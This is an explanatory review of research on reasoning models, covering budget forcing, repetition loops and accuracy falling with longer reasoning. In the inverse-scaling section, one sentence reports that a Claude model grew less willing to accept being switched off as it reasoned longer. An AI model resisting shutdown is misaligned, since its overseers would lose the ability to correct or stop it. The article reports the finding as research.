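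They then compared three versions of DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small model that had already been through RL. One had no further training, one had more RL with an outcome reward, and one had more RL that also rewarded progress. The third version started out more accurate, but all three responded similarly to forced continuation. Since all three had been through RL, the comparison cannot show whether RL itself makes a model respond better to "Wait".

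Another result is more favourable to the method. Qu and colleagues forced an early version of DeepScaleR, trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens, to continue up to 16,000, and it did about as well as the later version trained at 16,000. But their measure averages the shortfall from perfect accuracy over the whole budget, and the early version was already ahead at shorter lengths, so part of its score at 16,000 comes from its first 8,000 tokens.

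### Budget forcing after RL

In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) compared budget forcing before and after reinforcement learning (RL). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 525 of the s1.1 traces, then applied RL on 1,000 word problems from GSM8K. The reward favoured short correct answers and penalised wrong or unfinished ones. In testing, the model thought in steps of up to 256 tokens, with "Wait" inserted between steps. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

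| Thinking steps | Original model | Imitation only | Imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 43 |
| 2 | 42 | 43 | 58 |
| 4 | 50 | 54 | 65 |
| 8 | 53 | 62 | 66 |
| 16 | 52 | 62 | 67 |
| No forcing | 58 | 67 | 65 |

The model trained with RL was more accurate at every number of steps and used about 42% fewer tokens than the model trained with imitation alone. The imitation-only model gained slightly more per extra step, so Tarunokusumo and Cunha infer that it benefits more from budget forcing.

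The token counts suggest another reading. Without forced steps, the imitation-only model wrote 5,158 tokens per problem and scored 67%. With 16 forced steps, it wrote only 4,128 tokens and scored 62%, so its steep curve lies entirely below its natural length, as in the 8,000-token example. The model with RL naturally stopped after 669 tokens and scored 65%. Sixteen forced steps made its output four times as long, at 2,681 tokens, and raised its score by two percentage points. Some of the RL model's overall lead may also come from its RL training problems, which were of the same kind as the test problems.

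Other results after s1 were mixed. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a version that forces a model to continue until it is certain enough of its answer or runs out of budget. Accuracy stayed about the same for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could fall for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, prepared models for RL using traces that combined each model's own right and wrong attempts, with a written check after each one. They then forced these models to continue from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, and did the same with models that had only RL or had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The benefit of the extra tokens depended on both the earlier training and the task.

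*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test of the question that s1 left open. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with RL under a limit of 4,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens available, the trained model was about 30 points less accurate on AIME than the original, which kept improving as its budget grew. The researchers then deleted the trained model's end marker and answer and added "Wait", up to four times per problem.

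This did not change accuracy on AIME. It added 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that RL had compressed the model's reasoning, not just taught it to stop early. But the forced continuations added only about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens, so the model still left most of its 64,000-token budget unused. The experiment shows that "Wait" cannot restore the lost gains, but leaves open what the model would do with a much longer trace.

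### A cheap way to control length

The case for budget forcing is stronger for limiting thinking than for extending it. It needs no further training and always keeps the trace within the limit. Stating the limit in the prompt works much less well. When Muennighoff and colleagues gave s1 a token limit this way, it stayed within the limit in only 40% of test runs because it could not reliably count tokens. When they limited the number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps. Zavidnyi and colleagues likewise found that models largely ignore a budget in the prompt unless trained on such instructions.

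Forcing a model to answer also makes use of thinking that would otherwise be wasted. The original Qwen3.5-4B reached a 4,000-token limit before finishing on 96% of its attempts at GPQA Diamond questions. When the program ended the thinking at the limit and allowed a short answer, accuracy rose by 56.2 points. The same change added 14.5 points on LiveCodeBench and 8.9 on AIME, where a model that stops at 4,000 tokens has often not yet worked out the answer.

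## Reasoning that repeats itself

Adding "Wait" too often can send a model into a repetitive loop, but many reasoning models also loop on their own. When they loop, they repeat the same text until the token budget runs out and never give an answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens and trained small models on an artificial puzzle to find out why.

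### Temperature and greedy decoding

How often a model loops depends on its temperature, which changes the probabilities before the program draws a token. The standard formula, given in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026), raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales the results to total 100%, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature approaches 0, the most likely token's share approaches 100%. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, or temperature 0.

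### How often models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. They ran each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They chose this rule because a looser one, ten appearances of a 10-token string, mostly flagged harmless reuse of a formula. The table shows the share of responses that looped at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

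| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (OpenThinker3's teacher) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (with some added RL) | 45% |

Within each Qwen-based family, smaller models looped more. Harder problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the 20 easiest.

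The two OpenThinker3 models learned from QwQ-32B's traces, yet they looped more than QwQ-32B did. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. The students are also much smaller than their teacher, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of learning errors. But size cannot explain all of the difference, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has as many parameters as QwQ-32B and looped about nine times as often.

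The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," and they reached that point more often on easy problems.

### Two traces that never finish

Pipis and colleagues examined two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping traces in detail. The first trace is from a problem in which the letters A to L are randomly grouped into six pairs, and each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word. The six words are then listed alphabetically, and the task is to find the probability that the last one contains G.

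The model counted the possible pairings correctly. It then kept restating, with slight variations, that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order. The variations shrank until it was repeating one sentence, which it did until the budget ran out. It never reached a useful observation, such as that no pair can have both letters between H and L.

To see whether a better model would have escaped the final loop, the researchers cut the trace where that loop began and sampled 50 continuations each from QwQ-32B and OpenThinker3-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's.

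The second problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the four in even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which is not allowed. The model found the contradiction and started again, but made the same mistake five more times. It left this loop only by making a new mistake, and soon entered a second loop, repeating a few sums of three digits until the end.

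When the researchers cut this trace at the first contradiction, QwQ-32B corrected the mistake in all 50 continuations and OpenThinker3-1.5B did so in 19. When they cut it at the final loop, QwQ-32B also got stuck in all five of its greedy continuations. QwQ-32B's own learning errors may have caused this, or a long stretch of confused text may be enough to make even a better model get stuck.

### When the useful step is hard to learn

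Pipis and colleagues call the pattern in the first trace risk aversion. At many points in a solution, a model can either make progress or take a circular step, such as restating a fact. The circular step is easy to learn, while the useful one depends on the details of the problem. If the model cannot identify the useful step among several candidates, training spreads probability over all of them.

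The paper's Proposition 3.1 gives the exact result for an extreme case. Suppose the training traces take a circular step with probability p and the right step with probability 1 − p. The right step is one of n candidates, each right equally often, and the model cannot identify which one is right. Imitation training maximises the probability of the steps in the traces, so the model does best by matching their overall frequencies. It assigns probability p to the circular step and (1 − p)/n to each candidate.

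With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the right step gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. The circular step's probability is still 0.3, but it is now the most likely step, so greedy decoding takes it every time. With two candidates, each would get 0.35 and greedy decoding would still move forward, but with three, each would get about 0.23 and greedy decoding would take the circular step.

The researchers tested this on a star graph, a network in which several paths, called spokes, lead out from a central root. A separate starting point leads to the root, and the goal is at the end of one spoke. The model receives a list of the connections and must write a walk from the start to the goal. At every step, each training walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The only difficult decision was which spoke to take at the root.

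A transformer with about 85 million parameters, trained on two million such walks, failed to learn which spoke to take when there were five spokes of four steps each. Under greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal on only 5.5% of walks, while choosing a spoke at random would have succeeded on 20%. With spokes of only two steps, the right choice was easier to learn, and the model did not loop and had nearly perfect accuracy.

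Reducing the model's size made the loops reappear. On a slightly harder version of the short-spoke puzzle, a 12-layer model never returned from the root to the start under greedy decoding. A two-layer model did so about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer model about 53 times. This supports the idea that small reasoning models loop more because more of the useful steps are hard for them to learn.

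### When the same mistake returns

In the second trace, the model moved forward but made the same mistake after every restart. To study this pattern, Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that no choice was hard to learn. Each walk followed one of five spokes, chosen at random, to its end. If the goal was not there, the walk returned to the start and continued with a new random choice.

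A perfect learner would give each spoke a probability of 20%. The trained model came close, with errors of around five percentage points, but the errors persisted. The same spoke ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, compared with about 20% if the errors were unrelated. With greedy decoding, the model therefore kept returning to the same one or two spokes. On average, it visited its most frequent spoke 11.8 times, and it reached the goal on 44% of walks.

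At least part of the persistence must come from what the model learned, rather than from copying its earlier choices. The second-ranked spoke also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes it.

A third experiment combined the two mechanisms. Of ten spokes, the training walks took the right one half the time and each of four wrong ones 12.5% of the time. If the model cannot tell the ten apart, it can still identify a wrong spoke it has just tried and come back from, because that spoke is recorded in its own text. It can therefore learn the correct 12.5% for that spoke. The other nine share the remaining 87.5%, or about 9.7% each, so the spoke that has just failed becomes the most likely choice.

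Greedy decoding reached the goal on only 15% of these walks, and the model visited its most-visited spoke an average of 16.9 times. The second AIME trace fits this experiment better than it fits the experiment with equal probabilities, because QwQ-32B gave the right correction a high probability and its student did not.

### Why loops are hard to leave

Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. In both AIME traces, the probability of the most likely token rose towards 100% after the final loop began. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this on the star graph by making one training walk in a thousand go back and forth between the start and the root. The trained model's probability of returning to the start was about 0.3 at first and rose towards 1 as a loop continued. The researchers suggest that a few highly repetitive texts in a language model's original training data could have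 the same effect.

Chen and Wang work out how long a loop is likely to last by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a repeated sentence has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 99%, the chance of ten more repetitions is 13%. If each token has a probability of 99.99%, the chance of ten more repetitions is 98%, and the chance of 100 more is 82%.

A common setting called top-p can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop. It keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, often 90%. If the next token in the loop has a probability of at least 90%, the model can't choose any other. Chen and Wang gave eleven open models texts that repeated a sentence or short passage up to 200 times. With top-p at 90%, the models had no way to leave the loop by the last ten repetitions in 71% to 100% of the texts, depending on the model. Without top-p, every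 loop still had a small chance of ending.

### What a higher temperature fixes

All nine models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped less as the temperature rose, and developers choose temperature settings accordingly. NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1* page recommends running DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. For the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, the hosting company Together AI passes on a recommendation of 1.0 and warns that lower temperatures can collapse the reasoning trace.

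A higher temperature makes the model less likely to take the circular step, but it does not teach the model which step is right, so the model still needs extra attempts to find it. Even at high temperatures, where loops had almost disappeared, the OpenThinker3 models wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

The same happened on the star graph when the useful step was hard to learn. In a version whose training walks sometimes explored wrong spokes, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model reached the goal 72% of the time, while the perfect learner nearly always did. Errors were small in the puzzle with equal probabilities, and there temperature 1 brought accuracy to about 99%, with walks no longer than a perfect learner's. Pipis and colleagues therefore consider temperature a reasonable fix for small learning errors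 and a stopgap for large ones.

Developers also use a presence penalty, which lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared. Qwen recommends such a penalty, together with a temperature of 1.0, when its small model Qwen3.5-2B reasons about text. But it reports that the model is still more prone to "thinking loops" than others in the series, and warns that a larger penalty can make it mix languages. A penalty must also look back far enough. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), which tested a model with most of its specialised parts removed, reports that the software it used checked only the last 64 tokens by default, fewer than many of the repeated blocks contained.

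Chen and Wang show that a fixed repetition penalty can fail because it only raises the probability at which a loop becomes inescapable, and repetition can still push the tokens' probability past that threshold. They extended an existing method with a penalty that grows with each repetition and tested it on 1,800 responses in structured formats. The number of responses that looped until they reached the length limit fell from 150 to 0.

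### From the puzzle to real models

The star graph lets researchers change one cause at a time, but it has only a few possible steps, all known in advance. In a real trace, several causes act together, and researchers can't measure a step's probability exactly because many different sentences can express it. The direct evidence that both mechanisms occur in real models comes from two traces by one small model. Pipis and colleagues say the traces are consistent with the mechanisms but do not capture all the details. They also corrected a programming error in the star-graph experiments, and the correction changed some results but not the main conclusions.

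Evidence from a wider range of models supports parts of the account. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LoopBench, 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. With thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, though neither looped on AIME 2025. The researchers also found that models repeat ideas in different words before they repeat the exact words, as OpenThinker3-1.5B did with the pairs of letters.

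But Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and a model's size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Duan's figures combine statement loops, which repeat sentences, with numerical loops, which repeat digits. The table lists the two kinds of loop separately for two families of reasoning models.

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
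| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |

In both families, statement loops were rarer in larger models, as Pipis and colleagues would expect, but numerical loops were not. Statement loops were also much rarer in models without reasoning training, which fits the idea that models learn circular steps from traces full of restatements and fresh starts. Numerical loops were common in every type of open model, so they probably have another cause. Duan and colleagues link them to tasks that require very long calculations.

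### Training against loops

Pipis and colleagues propose two changes to the traces that a model imitates. One is to add short hints at the points in a teacher's trace that the student predicts least well. The other is to favour traces that take a new option when they return to an earlier decision. They tested the second idea on the star graph by subtracting 0.1 from the probability of each spoke already visited. The trained model never revisited a spoke under greedy decoding, and its accuracy rose from 44% to 100%. Neither change has yet been shown to work on a real reasoning model.

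Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, describes a method that trains a model on its own loops instead. A program finds the token at which the model begins to repeat itself. Training then lowers the probability of that token and raises the probability of up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions at that point. The share of looping responses fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for an early version of a Liquid AI model with 2.6 billion parameters, and from 22.9% to 1% for Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding.

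Test scores rose too, although the training taught no new mathematics or programming. So the models could already solve some of the problems they had been looping on. After this training, both models did best at low temperatures, which suggests that higher temperatures had helped mainly by preventing loops. Training for too long often created new loops.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-English models, applied the method to six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. It measured looping after each stage of training, at temperatures of 0.1 to 0.6. Four repetitions could count as a loop, so the rates are not comparable with those of Pipis and colleagues.

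| Model size (parameters) | Before imitation training | After imitation training | After training against loops | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 7 billion | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 375 billion | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average of all six | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Imitation training increased looping in all six models. RL did not bring the loops back, but they were already rare when it began, so these results cannot show whether RL alone would have removed them. In the Phi-4 models, a small amount of RL made almost no difference. Pipis and colleagues point out that RL resembles training on a model's own best attempts, so a step that is hard for the model to learn may remain hard.

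RL can also target repetition directly. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reduces the reward when too much of a trace is repetitive, and there is evidence that penalising failed traces also reduces repetition. *DeLoop* (2026) trains agents, which act in steps and use tools, to prefer a different action to one they have been repeating.

Preventing repeated text does not always help a model make progress. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes small edits to a model's internal workings that reduced word-for-word loops. But on difficult factual questions, models with 26 and 31 billion parameters often kept correcting themselves until the budget ran out. The larger model could spend thousands of tokens on the title of one television episode, a title it had apparently not learned. A detector that looks for identical text misses many of these cases because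 the wording keeps changing.

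## Reasoning that moves away from a right answer

A model caught in a loop usually doesn't answer, but sometimes a model finishes and its extra reasoning has led it from a right answer to a wrong one. When accuracy falls as a model thinks for longer, researchers call it inverse scaling in test-time compute. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to produce this effect and tested nine reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

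### Three tasks and two ways of varying length

The simplest task is counting. The model reads that you have, for example, an apple and an orange, then reads one to five irrelevant passages, and then has to answer how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The irrelevant passages are statements about probabilities in one version of the task and Python code in another. Each version has 2,500 questions.

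In the second task, the model predicts the grades of 500 real students from habits such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours predict the actual grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. The third task consists of 200 logic-grid puzzles, in which the model must work out from written clues which properties belong together. The largest grids need about 6,400 tokens if the model makes no false starts, well within the 16,000 it could use for reasoning.

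The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they requested a budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and told the model to use all of it. For OpenAI's models, they chose a low, medium or high setting instead. They compared accuracy across the requested budgets. In the natural set-up, they collected five answers to each question without mentioning a budget, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

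### Where longer reasoning hurt and where it didn't

The table shows how results changed with longer reasoning. "No clear change" includes trends too noisy to classify.

| Task | Set-up | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with mathematics | Controlled | Worse | No clear change | No clear change |
| Counting, with mathematics | Natural | Worse | No clear change | Worse |
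| Counting, with code | Controlled | Worse | Better | No clear change |
| Counting, with code | Natural | Worse | No clear change | No clear change |
| Predicting grades | Controlled | Worse | No clear change | Worse |
| Predicting grades | Natural | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Logic grids | Controlled | Better, unevenly | No clear change | No clear change |
| Logic grids | Natural | Worse | Worse | Worse |

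Claude Opus 4's accuracy at counting two objects fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on questions with irrelevant mathematics. It fell to about 80% on questions with irrelevant code and a requested budget. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural set-up when the question contained five irrelevant statements. Its result on the logic grids in the controlled set-up is uncertain, because the paper describes it as a pronounced fall in one place and as flat to noisy in another.

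In the traces on the counting task, models start with the irrelevant details, consider the simple answer, and then go back to the details, trying to use everything in the question. A related test used trivial questions worded to resemble famous puzzles. One gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday and asks how many rooms there are. Models often noted the resemblance to the birthday paradox and applied its solution. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate on these questions, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

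On the grades task, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it answered without reasoning. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. This effect disappeared for every model except o3-mini when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students and their grades.

Longer reasoning did not hurt performance on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K and a set of word problems with irrelevant information added, so distraction alone is not enough to cause the effect. Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being switched off. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned for longer, while o3's share rose slightly.

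### Does the length cause the errors?

A model that misreads a question may both write more and make more mistakes. Suppose a model answers one question 100 times. In 20 runs it misreads the question at the start, writes 8,000 tokens and is right 20% of the time. In the other 80 it writes 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. The long runs are much less accurate, but the misreading caused both the length and the errors, so stopping those runs earlier might not correct any of their answers.

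Only the controlled set-up answers this objection. The natural set-up compares answers to the same question, which rules out question difficulty as the explanation, but the longest of five answers may still be the one in which the model got confused. In the controlled set-up, the researchers choose the budget before the model starts, so every budget has about the same share of runs in which the model gets confused. If length had no effect of its own, accuracy in the example would be 76% at every budget.

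The fall in the Claude models' accuracy on the counting tasks is the best evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. Confusion may explain DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70% to 30%, which appeared only in the natural set-up. It may also explain the logic-grid results. All nine models did worse in their longer natural traces, but the three Claude models and o3-mini did better when the researchers requested larger budgets.

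The prompt that sets a budget instructs the model in capital letters to use all its tokens, which may change more than the length of its reasoning. Gema and colleagues checked this with a milder prompt, which gave a budget but said the model did not have to use it all. The Claude models still lost accuracy on the counting task with irrelevant mathematics, though the two newer ones did so only when there were several distractions.

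Other studies of natural traces also find that shorter ones are more accurate. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest answer to a question was correct up to 34.5 percentage points more often than the longest. *Re²* (2026) reports the same pattern with 128 answers per problem. To find where the errors began, the researchers cut wrong traces short and had the model continue from the cut. For most of these traces, continuing from just the first 20% was much less likely to succeed than starting again. Bad starts therefore probably explain much of the link between length and error in natural traces.

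### Answers that flip as the budget grows

Budget forcing, the method introduced with s1, also lets researchers choose how long a model reasons. Zhou, Ling and colleagues used it in *When More Thinking Hurts* (April 2026) to track individual answers. They gave 60 AIME problems to s1 and to a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. An answer flip is a change from right to wrong, or wrong to right, between one budget and the next.

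The distilled model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, s1's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.8%. Zhou and colleagues report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, the distilled model lost more right answers than it gained. In 54 of the 80 losses they read, the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In one counting problem, it had the correct answer of 220 at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had changed the answer to 198 after reasoning that it might have counted some cases twice.

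However, the flip counts cannot be right as described. They are supposed to include every flip between a given budget and 16,000 tokens. Starting from 1,000 tokens, the paper lists 142 changes to right answers and 31 to wrong ones, a net gain of 111 right answers on only 60 problems. The number of right answers lost also rises from 31 to 83 as the starting budget increases, which is impossible because each shorter range lies within the longer ones. The distilled model's final drop of 0.9 points equals about half a problem. The individual cases show that models do abandon right answers, but the counts are poor evidence of how often or at what length.

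Zhou and colleagues also checked 312 traces in which the distilled model had naturally written more than 8,000 tokens. Accuracy fell with length at about the same rate as under budget forcing. Since these are natural traces, harder problems or early confusion could explain the fall.

### Wasteful and harmful overthinking

Much of what a model writes after finding an answer changes nothing. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, June 2026) distinguishes this wasted text from reasoning that leads the model away from a right answer. The researchers cut each trace at every line break and forced the model to answer from what it had written so far. They counted everything after the first right answer as overthinking, which they called "verbose" if the final answer was still right and harmful if it was wrong.

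The table shows the results, in per cent, for two language models. The last column is the share of all traces that reached a right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one.

| Model | Test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first right answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
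| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Reasoning helped on balance, since full traces did much better than no reasoning on both tests. The gain looks even larger if each trace stops at its first right answer, but that requires knowing the answer and counts lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random at ten points in its trace would hit the right one at least once 94% of the time. Real models don't make a fresh guess each time, but one that switches between two options will often pass through the right one. The AIME percentages are also imprecise, since they could come from as few as 12 problems for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1.

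Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck cannot explain most of the effect. They also tested models on questions about pictures. Harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), even though a lucky guess is less likely without options. But the questions differed between the two formats, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

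They then tried a stopping rule that does not require knowing the right answer. The model stopped once its forced answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. On the picture tests, this cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Stopping after two unchanged answers cut more steps and lowered accuracy further, to 63.2%. Further reasoning spoils some right answers and repairs some wrong ones, as it does when a model reviews a finished answer, and a rule that only shortens the trace prevents both kinds of change.

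The researchers had another model classify what went wrong in 4,842 harmful traces from the picture tests. Most errors came from misreading the picture or from faulty logic. Arithmetic slips were not the most common cause for any model on any test. In one trace about a food web, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation.

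### Why accuracy might rise and then fall

As a model's reasoning gets longer, its accuracy often rises to a peak and then falls. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found this pattern for DeepSeek-R1 on several AIME problems and when the model multiplied medium-length numbers. Reasoning length made almost no difference for shorter or longer numbers, because the model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve.

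*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to MATH-500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and 44.4% in the longest, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 84.4% in its longest group, only a few points below its peak. The paper interprets DeepSeek-R1's longest traces as a sign that the model is struggling. If so, the drop in accuracy is at least partly because the model produces long traces on the problems and runs where it struggles.

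Two other explanations hold that a long chain of steps is itself a source of error. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, start from the fact that a model can divide the same work into a few large steps or many small ones. Suppose a problem has T operations, such as additions, and the model solves it in N steps. At each step, it may set up the wrong sub-problem, with probability T/C, or solve the sub-problem wrongly, with probability T/(NM). C reflects the largest problems the model has trained on, and M measures how much work it can handle in one step. Every step must go right, so the accuracy is

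A(N) = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]^N

where α is a constant that does not depend on N. The table works this out for T = 24, M = 40, C = 800 and α = 1.

| Steps (N) | Chance that one step is right | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 3 | 78% | 47% |
| 6 | 87% | 44% |
| 12 | 92% | 37% |
| 24 | 95% | 26% |

Splitting a problem into smaller steps makes each step easier but creates more chances for error. Accuracy therefore peaks at an intermediate reasoning length. The formula predicts that this length is longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models.

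Wu and colleagues tested this with small transformers that solved chains of additions and could be told how many additions to do per step. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The experimenters chose the number of steps, so the fall cannot be due to models taking more steps when they are confused. On hard competition problems, the best length was 14 steps for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for one with 72 billion.

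RL with an outcome reward moved the small transformer towards the five-step solution, because that length earned the reward most often. In this case, the training corrected overthinking, though the model only had to choose among a few lengths it had already learned.

The formula describes how finely a model divides its work, but it does not separately model checking or backtracking, which lead a model to abandon an answer it has already reached. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) points out that the formula also relies on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty. That paper's own theory still leads to the same conclusion, that more capable models do best with fewer steps.

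In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) blame the limits of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. They argue that as a trace grows, attention spreads over more text and the model loses track of the current state of the problem, so errors become more likely with each step even if the steps are equally hard. For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate of 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for every step taken, which makes 5% at step 30. Under this estimate, the chance of a trace without errors falls to 50% after about 22 steps, compared with about 64% if the error rate stayed at 2%.

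Guo and colleagues' main test is a puzzle in which the model rearranges a list by swapping neighbouring items. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30 and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. They then compared their account with one based on the difficulty of the steps. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, that they expected under each account.

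| Test | If step difficulty is the cause | If attention is the cause | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on traces of the best length | At least 5 | Less than 3 | 0.9 |
| Prompting for longer reasoning | More than 10 | Less than 2 | 0.8 |

Both results favour the attention account, but the comparison has weaknesses. Guo and colleagues chose the rival account's predictions themselves, and Wu and colleagues never made them. The formula in *When More is Less* does not predict a large gain from asking for more steps, since steps beyond the best number lower accuracy. The training test used only one model, with 8 billion parameters. And when the researchers told twelve models the right number of steps, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on average, which meets the threshold they set for supporting the rival account.

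They also found that accuracy falls faster with depth than a constant error rate would predict. But this fits both accounts, because in Wu and colleagues' formula the chance of setting up a step wrongly grows with the size of the whole problem. Distinguishing the accounts would require comparing equally hard steps early and late in the same trace. The direct evidence about attention is also weak, since the measured spreading of attention accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the theory requires.

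Guo and colleagues accept that both mechanisms may operate at once. But their experiments mostly compare shorter problems with longer ones, so they show that long computations are prone to error, not that thinking more about a given problem does harm. When they asked models to reason for longer on the same puzzles, accuracy rose very slightly. Letting the models call an exact search program helped far more, raising accuracy on puzzles of more than 20 swaps from 17–42% to 76–94%.

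### Newer models

The newest models that Gema and colleagues tested date from spring 2025. The closest evidence on later models comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of six models from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Larger token budgets mostly helped. Raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

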